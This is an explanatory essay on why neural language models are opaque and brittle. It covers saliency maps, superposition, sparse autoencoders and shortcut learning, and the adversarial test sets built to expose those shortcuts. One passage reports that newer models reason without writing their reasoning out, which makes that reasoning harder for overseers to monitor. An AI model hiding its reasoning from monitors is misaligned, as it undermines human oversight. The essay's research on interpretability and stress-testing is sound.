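# Opacity and brittleness of neural language models as reasons for interpreting them

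## The argument from opacity and brittleness to explanation

A neural language model is a program that takes in text and computes a prediction from it, such as a label for the text, a missing word or the next word of a reply. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the predictions on example texts are mostly right. The resulting model often works well, but it can fail in odd ways. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes a sentiment model, which sorts texts into positive and negative, that wrongly chose "positive" because of the three words "tony hawk style". Tony Hawk is a skateboarder whose name has no bearing on whether a text is favourable, and few people would have thought to check it. The paper reports that cases like this leave researchers and practitioners asking "why did my model make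 this prediction?", which is the question interpretability research tries to answer.

### From text to prediction

An answer has to refer to something that happens between the text and the label. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table of numbers, and that row is the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which update the list of numbers at each position. The attention block mixes in information from other positions (in models that write text, only from earlier ones), so the numbers for "bank"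 can differ depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings". The feed-forward block then transforms the list at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the list it received. The list at one position after one layer is an activation.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final list into a score for each possible output, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. That is the prediction. In a sentiment model the possible outputs are two labels. In a model that writes text they are all the tokens of the vocabulary; the program picks one, appends it and runs again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of such steps:

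P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Given the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", BERT, a model that fills in blanks, assigned a probability of 47.1% to "nurse", 16.4% to "woman" and 10.0% to "doctor".

All of this is arithmetic, so one can calculate how the result would change if an input number were slightly different. The gradient collects these rates of change, one for every input number. Suppose that raising one number in the embedding of "her" by 0.01 raises the score for "nurse" by 0.02. The gradient at that number is then about 2, and its exact value is the limit of this ratio as the change shrinks towards zero. An embedding holds hundreds of numbers or more, so Wallace and colleagues reduce each token's gradient to one figure, the square root of the sum of squares. They use the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that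 training reduces, rather than of the score, and treat the model's own output as the right answer. The prediction is sensitive to tokens with large figures. In the BERT sentence these were "her" and "emergency", which is useful to know for anyone concerned about gender stereotypes. A saliency map shows these figures as colours over the text.

### From single-task models to general ones

The 2019 toolkit handled six tasks, including answering questions about a passage, tagging names and filling in blanks, mostly with a separate model for each. A general-purpose model now does all of these and many more. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The report also calls performance "jagged" because in early 2026 leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science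 but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. According to a line from the report quoted in Computer Weekly, how and why the models behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

AllenNLP, the library underneath the toolkit, went into maintenance mode, and its makers promised bug fixes only until December 16, 2022. Later papers still use the argument. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, cite the 2019 paper when they describe large language models as complex and opaque. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes much the same case for models that help people check facts, because users need to know how a model reached a verdict to decide whether to rely on it.

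In 2019 a prediction was usually a single label or tag, so it was clear what "why this prediction?" was asking about. A chatbot's answer is a sequence of perhaps several hundred next-token predictions, and a user who asks why the chatbot gave that answer is rarely asking about any single token.

### The argument step by step

Wallace and colleagues make their case in a few sentences at the head of a software paper. Spelled out, it runs like this:

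1. Neural language models are increasingly accurate, and on some narrow tasks they seem to outdo people. They are still imperfect: they latch on to superficial patterns, reflect social biases and fall well short of people on many other tasks.
2. The models are opaque. People cannot tell, from what they can see of a model, why it gave an output.
3. The models break in counterintuitive ways. Part of this is brittleness: a model's output changes a lot, or wrongly, after a change to the input that should not matter.
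4. End users are therefore puzzled, and developers lack a robust understanding of their own system.
5. Interpretation methods, which are procedures for producing explanations of a model's behaviour, can explain specific predictions, and such explanations reduce the opacity.
6. So developers and researchers should have tools that make these methods easy to apply to any model.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. The paper supports this step with worked demonstrations and citations to earlier work, but it contains no experiment in which an end user or a developer did anything better with an explanation than without one. That is normal for a software paper, but it means the claim needs evidence from elsewhere. The part of step four about developers also depends on step five. According to the paper, developers lack understanding because they rarely use interpretations, and they rarely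 use them because the existing code was hard to apply to their own models. This follows only if interpretations provide understanding.

The demonstrations cover three uses of the toolkit. The first is uncovering biases. The toolkit showed that a question-answering model relied on words shared by the question and the passage, and that a model for textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither) inferred a contradiction from the word "politics". The second use is finding decision rules. For a model that tags people, organisations and locations, the toolkit removed as many words from the input as it could without changing a tag. The words "in downtown" were enough to keep a location tag, and "named" was enough to keep a person tag. The third use is diagnosing errors, as in the "tony hawk style" example.

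### One prediction or the whole model

Each of those demonstrations starts from an explanation of one prediction, called a local explanation. A global explanation covers the whole model or some general aspect of it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that someone whose loan application failed needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias across all applications needs a global one.

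By that standard, two of the toolkit's uses claim a little too much. A bias and a decision rule are both general facts about a model, and a single sentence in which "in downtown" sufficed can only suggest a rule. Someone still has to try the phrase in other sentences. The toolkit can help by running over many inputs in a batch and pooling the results, but a gap remains between local explanations and general facts, because local explanations can be unstable. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that changing one pixel of an image may make the saliency map look very different.

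The toolkit's explanations are also post hoc, meaning that a method computes them for a finished model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that is readable by design. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for natural language processing (NLP), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) list the advantages of post hoc methods. These methods leave the model's performance unchanged, often work on many kinds of model, and are available after something has gone wrong, when a court or a regulator wants to know why. Madsen and colleagues also accept as a valid concern the frequent criticism that the explanations may be false.

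### What explanation is wanted for

The reasoning predates the toolkit. Wallace and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim on criteria that are hard to define, such as safety and fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim begin by conceding that many systems need no explanation, including ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say an explanation is unnecessary when a bad result has no serious consequences, or when a system has been studied and used in practice long enough that people trust it despite its imperfections.

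They argue that the need arises from incompleteness, meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system and so cannot simply optimise or test for it. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but nobody can quantify a failure they did not think of. Safety is one of their examples, since no one can list every scenario in which a system might fail at a complex task. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs just twenty tokens long, and no tester would reach "tony hawk style" by working through them.

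Lipton, a year earlier, was more sceptical. He observed that papers often called a model interpretable without saying what that meant or why it was useful. The reasons he found for wanting interpretability included trust, causal insight, performance in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. In each case, he argued, people ask for interpretations because a good score on test data does not capture what matters in use. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, adds a simpler example. If basketballs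 are the only orange objects in a dataset, a classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on held-out images from the same source.

His treatment of trust shows why brittleness belongs in the argument. If trust means only confidence that a model performs well, then measured accuracy is enough and explanation adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model does no extra harm if it errs only where people also err, but a model that fails where people succeed may always need human supervision.

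A model can be easy to interpret and still be brittle, though. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose a simple statistical model for its scores partly because people can interpret it. Applicants can still improve their debt ratio without spending less, by asking for a higher credit limit. An explanation can at most help somebody notice a weakness like this, and that person must then be able to act on it.

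### Two promises to two groups

An end user receives a model's outputs but did not build it. A developer trains, adapts or maintains the model or the product around it. According to the 2019 argument, explanations should benefit each group in a different way. The two benefits are easy to confuse because the same coloured words can serve as the explanation in both cases.

A developer who learns that three words drove the sentiment model's label can search the training data for the skateboarder's name, add texts that break the pattern, retrain the model and check the result. An end user can only discount that one label, and only if the explanation arrives in time and makes sense without technical knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected people's needs to vary with how much time they have and what they already know.

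An explanation can help developers without helping users, and vice versa. An account of what an internal component computes might lead a developer to a fault but mean nothing to the person using the product. Lipton notes that a diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, without revealing how the model works. A developer looking for the cause of an error might get little from that. Calderon and Reichart found a related split in the literature. They used a language model to select and classify about 2,000 relevant papers from more than 14,000, and found that papers from outside NLP rarely explained internal components. Researchers in other fields wrote those papers, so the finding is only indirect evidence about chatbot users.

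Increased user trust, which Wallace and colleagues list among the benefits of interpretation, is a benefit only when the model's output deserves it. An explanation that made people more confident in the "tony hawk style" label would have done harm by encouraging overreliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Sun states the aim better, as helping users decide whether and how to rely on an output.

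Interpreting language models has more to offer developers now that the models have grown. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers a user unrequested affirmation. Developers can see this behaviour but not its cause, and the paper treats understanding the model as the first step towards steering it.

### Where people disagree

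Much of the dispute is about whether post hoc explanations are true. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Lipton warned early that a method tuned to please its audience could produce plausible but misleading explanations. Sun now treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own test.

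Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes entrenches bad practice and that developers should instead build models people can read. Madsen and colleagues reply that readable models are hard to design, usually fit only one task, and are rare in industry. They add that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is readable.

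It is also unclear how much explaining a model adds to testing it. A developer could run the model on many inputs and record where it fails. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation could do more, by finding root causes and predicting failures before they occur, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

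Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that researchers should test whether an explanation method helps people in the way it is claimed to. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose, researchers should give it to doctors and look at the diagnoses. Madsen and colleagues report that NLP researchers rarely do this, because such studies take a long time and each one covers a single application.

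## Why the workings of a language model are hard to read

People call a model opaque for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or state may keep the system secret. The person looking at it may lack the technical skill to follow it. Or the difficulty may come from machine learning itself, because calculation in a very large number of dimensions doesn't match "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Publishing the code addresses secrecy, and hiring an expert makes up for a lack of skill. Neither would have helped with the sentiment model that treated "tony hawk style" as a sign of praise, since anyone could download that model and the people puzzled by it were researchers in the field.

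*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes three things that skilled people with full access to a system may still not know. They may not know the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the code carries it out. Or they may not know what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing another. Cosmologists, for instance, knew which function they wanted to compute but found coding errors in standard software only when they ran the same calculation in two packages and compared the results. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which nobody could discover by reading the program.

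Programmers wrote the code that runs a Transformer, and software can log every number in a run. Developers also know the training procedure that adjusted the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. But the finished weights carry out a different algorithm, which nobody wrote. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* similarly says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behaviour they see.

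Following a language model's arithmetic by hand would not make its workings clear. A model with 32 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about a thousand years to process a single token. More importantly, Creel argues that even a complete trace would leave people unsure how much each neuron contributed and why the network got the answer right.

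### Features spread over many neurons

A feed-forward block multiplies its incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, passes each result through a simple function, and multiplies the outputs by a second table. The neurons are the values between the two multiplications. The function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Many neurons in large language models are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is a date". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. In image models, some neurons come close to representing a single feature, responding only to curves, for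 example. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seemed rare in large language models.

Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in activation space. When the feature is present, the model adds that direction, multiplied by the feature's strength, to the activation. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. A direction usually involves many numbers at once, which researchers call a distributed representation.

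Spreading features across neurons is by itself only an inconvenience. Suppose two neurons carry two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, so neither can be interpreted alone. But because the two directions are at right angles, anyone who knows them can recover the strength of each feature exactly. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is harder to deal with. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so some features have to overlap.

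### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three features and two numbers. Let the features be the topics medicine, football and tax, with directions 120 degrees apart:

medicine = (1, 0)  
football = (−0.5, 0.87)  
tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of two directions is their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For medicine and football it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs have the same overlap. A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. Because the directions overlap, the other features also affect the result. For instance, the reading for medicine is its true strength minus half the combined strength of football and tax.

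| Features present | Activation | Medicine reads | Football reads | Tax reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine at 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Medicine at 1, football at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Medicine at 1, football at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only medicine is present, a ReLU turns the two false readings of −0.5 into zero, so all three readings are correct. When medicine and football are both present at full strength, each reads as half. If medicine is at full strength and football is at only 0.4, football reads as zero. A text about all three topics produces the same activation as a text about none of them, so no method can tell the two texts apart from that activation.

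The second number rises with football, falls with tax and does not change with medicine, while the first responds to all three topics. Someone who studied either neuron alone would find it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one topic.

The arrangement works well if features are sparse, meaning usually absent. If each topic occurred independently in half of all texts, two or more would appear together in half of all texts. If each occurred in one text in twenty, they would appear together in about 0.7%. The arrangement also works better in larger spaces, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the result as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

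Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks on synthetic data to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

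### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover separate features from a model's activations. It takes in an activation x of N numbers and computes strengths f₁ to f_M for a larger number M of features. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂, the sum of M learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. In a common version, strengths cannot be negative and training minimises

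‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

The penalty on strengths is needed because an activation can have more than one reading. In the example above, the three directions sum to zero, so medicine at 1 gives the same activation as medicine at 2 with football and tax at 1 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first reading and 4 in the second, so training favours the first. The penalty therefore assumes that features are sparse, and it gives the wrong reading whenever a text does combine all three.

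Even when autoencoders succeed in breaking a model's activity into features, the list of features is long. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with one for each of its 26 layers and 425,984 features in all. The researchers compared how the model processed an input and an altered version of it, and scored each feature for its influence on the output. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score.

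Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports the same difficulty with conversations. Autoencoders work on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular token. The team tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. In one test, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 (the answer is 88). The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A judge model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from averaged features and 95% from per-token ones.

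Autoencoders also leave gaps, because x̂ never quite equals x and no feature describes what the model computes with the difference. Bushnaq (2024), in a series of forum comments titled *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with the rebuilt ones usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old and rests on extrapolation, but the gap remains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* had to add the reconstruction error back in to keep Gemma's outputs unchanged.

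The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in activations from chat-formatted text but did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

A feature's meaning can also shift with the context. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A component that is active on all of these cases could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the data could not settle which. A developer who wanted to remove a gender bias would need to know, since only one reading implies that the model infers gender from profession. Testing sentences about female doctors could resolve the ambiguity, but only for someone who already suspected it.

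### Whether neurons need untangling at all

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons in feed-forward blocks give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. Such a description includes few neurons, but those neurons could still be hard to understand.

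In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find the circuit in an image model that was first used to argue for superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later part of the network uses the combination. Almost none of the neurons in the image model's last layer were readable, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret.

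On this account, most neurons that seem to have several functions began with one and extended it to related inputs. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the end result might well call those inputs unrelated.

Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with published weights, count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used weaker tools on an older model and rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The essay acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation the researchers count and on what they accept as one job. There is no neutral way to decide what counts as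 one job. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and mainly used one that they admitted was slightly circular, in which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer support from outside Goodfire. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in text about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in text about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if only the text that activates it is considered. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

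The evidence is recent and the question is not settled. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Goodfire had been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, so the company has a commercial stake in the answer. Some of the company's figures should also be read with care. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable, and reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This result is open to Bushnaq's objection to autoencoder scores, that in a model that already predicts well, a small rise in error can correspond to a large drop in training compute.

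### Models behind an interface

All of these methods require the model's weights. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually sends text through a programming interface and receives text back. Some providers also return a few token probabilities. The company never sees the activations, so it cannot run an autoencoder on them or look up a neuron. It also cannot compute gradients, which requires working backwards through the weights, so it cannot use the gradient-based saliency maps in the 2019 toolkit or the method that Arora and colleagues use to trace which neurons caused an output.

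The company can still remove a word from the input or paraphrase a sentence and see how the output changes. It can also read any reasoning the model writes before its answer, if the provider shows it. This written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

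In Burrell's terms, this is secrecy, and the owner could end it by granting access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Ordinary customers would still have to switch to a model with published weights to look inside. Even an outsider with full access would have the same problem as the developer in interpreting the numbers.

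### How much of a leading model people can read

Developers can read only parts of a leading model's computation. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025). It gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems it could solve directly.

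Much of the newer work identifies particular concepts in a model without trying to explain the full mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved "lens", a calculation that turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of concepts the model represents there. In the team's tests, it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, serve a similar purpose.

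The highest percentages come from models with published weights. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on the architectures they keep private. The 90% figure for Qwen3-32B is the share of neurons whose function can be named, which doesn't mean that 90% of the model's answers can be explained. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so a person could understand each one and still have to work out how they combined to produce the answer.

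## Why language models fail in ways people do not expect

Language models fail in places where people would not, which makes their opacity more of a problem. Many of their stranger failures, like the one on "tony hawk style", come from shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what makes it right.

### How a shortcut earns a high score

Much of the early evidence comes from textual entailment, a task in which a model judges how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction", with 500 training pairs each. Suppose also that the word "not" appears in the hypothesis of 400 of the contradictions but only 50 of the other pairs.

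Training here reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Contradictions make up 89% of the 450 pairs with the word "not" and 18% of the 550 pairs without it. If a model learns to depend only on "not" and outputs those two percentages as its probabilities of contradiction, its average loss is 0.42, which is 40% lower, even though it never compares the two sentences. If it always picks the likelier label, it is right on 400 of the contradictions and 450 of the other pairs, or 85% of all pairs.

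*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) points out that when a crude rule is usually correct, training does little to make a model learn what a person would do in the harder cases. The errors the rule leaves still change the model's weights, but a second shortcut may be the easiest way to remove some of those errors.

The test score does not reveal the problem either, because the test set usually comes from the same collection, like the held-out images in the basketball example. The score changes only when somebody brings in pairs from elsewhere:

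| Test set of 1,000 pairs | Contradictions with "not" | Other pairs with "not" | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 400 + 450 | 85% |
| "Not" equally common in both | 225 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 225 + 275 | 50% |
| Pattern reversed | 50 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 50 + 100 | 15% |

Random guessing would also give 50%. A different model that compared the sentences properly, but made mistakes on a random 15% of pairs, would score about 85% on all three test sets, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their scores on the first set.

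### Where the patterns come from

The invented example exaggerates something real. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined SNLI and MultiNLI, the two standard collections of sentence pairs for this task. For each premise, a paid online worker had written three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

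The researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, nothing entails or contradicts the hypothesis, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

It could do so because the workers had habits. To contradict a premise, they often used a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something that might be true, they added a cause or a purpose. To write something that was certainly true, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", or dropped words, so these sentences tended to be short. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors. Gururangan and colleagues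 call such clues annotation artefacts. No single word was nearly as common as "not" was in the example above, so the classifier had to combine many weak clues.

To see whether leading models used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the pairs their classifier got right ("Easy") and wrong ("Hard"). The best of the three models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The score on the Hard pairs limits that conclusion, because a model that used only the classifier's clues, and in the same way, would have got every Hard pair wrong.

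The problem affected more than two collections. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), another team found in 2018 that, on six of ten entailment datasets, models without access to the premise beat a baseline that always picks the most common label.

Some shortcuts involve both sentences, such as choosing entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", this rule gives the right answer when the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". Because it ignores word order, it also wrongly chooses entailment when the hypothesis is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise had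 a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle these with another shortcut about negation.

### When the pattern breaks

Two studies built inputs on which a suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer. The earlier one, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is quoted from the paragraph. Jia and Liang ended the paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

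A program wrote the first draft of the sentence. It started from a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" and swapped some words for related or opposite ones, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then chose a fake answer of the right grammatical type and combined it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar, and others threw out any sentence that was ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer.

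In one reading-comprehension test, researchers asked a model which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and it correctly found John Elway in the accompanying paragraph. When they added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, adding such sentences lowered the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model took its answer from the added sentence.

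The fall to 36.4 is a worst case, because the researchers tried up to five sentences on each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. When they chose one sentence at random, the sixteen models scored between 30.4 and 56.0, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

This is brittleness, because an extra sentence about Jeff Dean should not change the models' answers. The models were too insensitive to differences in meaning, and treated a sentence about number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV as though it answered a question about age 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang call this overstability. Image classifiers have the opposite problem, oversensitivity, when invisible noise changes their output. A developer who tested the language models only with typos and paraphrases would probably have missed the overstability.

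McCoy and colleagues tested whether models rely on the word-overlap rule or two narrower versions of it. One version assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other assumes that a premise entails any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". The researchers wrote sentence templates and used them to generate a test set of 30,000 pairs, which they named HANS. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

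They then trained four models on MultiNLI. BERT, the strongest, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the rules work, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where they fail, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for runs of words and 16% for clauses, where guessing would score 50%. It got every pair wrong in which the subject and object were swapped, such as treating "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying that the lawyer visited the doctor.

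The sentences are odd, and some are hard for people too. Online workers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did equally well on both halves of the sample, while BERT's errors were almost all in one half, as expected if it relied on the shortcut. BERT also did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the failure to MultiNLI, which did too little to train the model to use that information.

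None of these studies needed an interpretation method, because the researchers already suspected a shortcut and could build a test for it.

### Why removing a shortcut is difficult

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the training examples that contain a known pattern can create a new one. If someone removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, and it becomes a clue that a pair is *not* a contradiction. Because the deleted examples are correct and the problem is their proportion in the collection, the researchers suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

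Developers can also add training examples that break the pattern. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

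McCoy and colleagues got better results by adding 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT trained on the larger set scored 100% on all parts of HANS. To check that it had not just memorised the templates, they withheld some sentence types from training and tested BERT on those. It did well on several. But when its training data included passive sentences only in pairs without entailment, it scored 0% on passive sentences with entailment, as if it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything. On a separate set of pairs about comparisons, the added training raised accuracy on the difficult half from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

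Another response was to collect harder data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced an entailment dataset on which models given only the hypothesis do poorly. On its second and third parts, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 43% when trained on the new data alone, while a version given only the hypotheses scored about 42%. Relying on the hypothesis alone no longer produced a high score, but adding the premise barely improved it.

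### Sentence patterns in larger models

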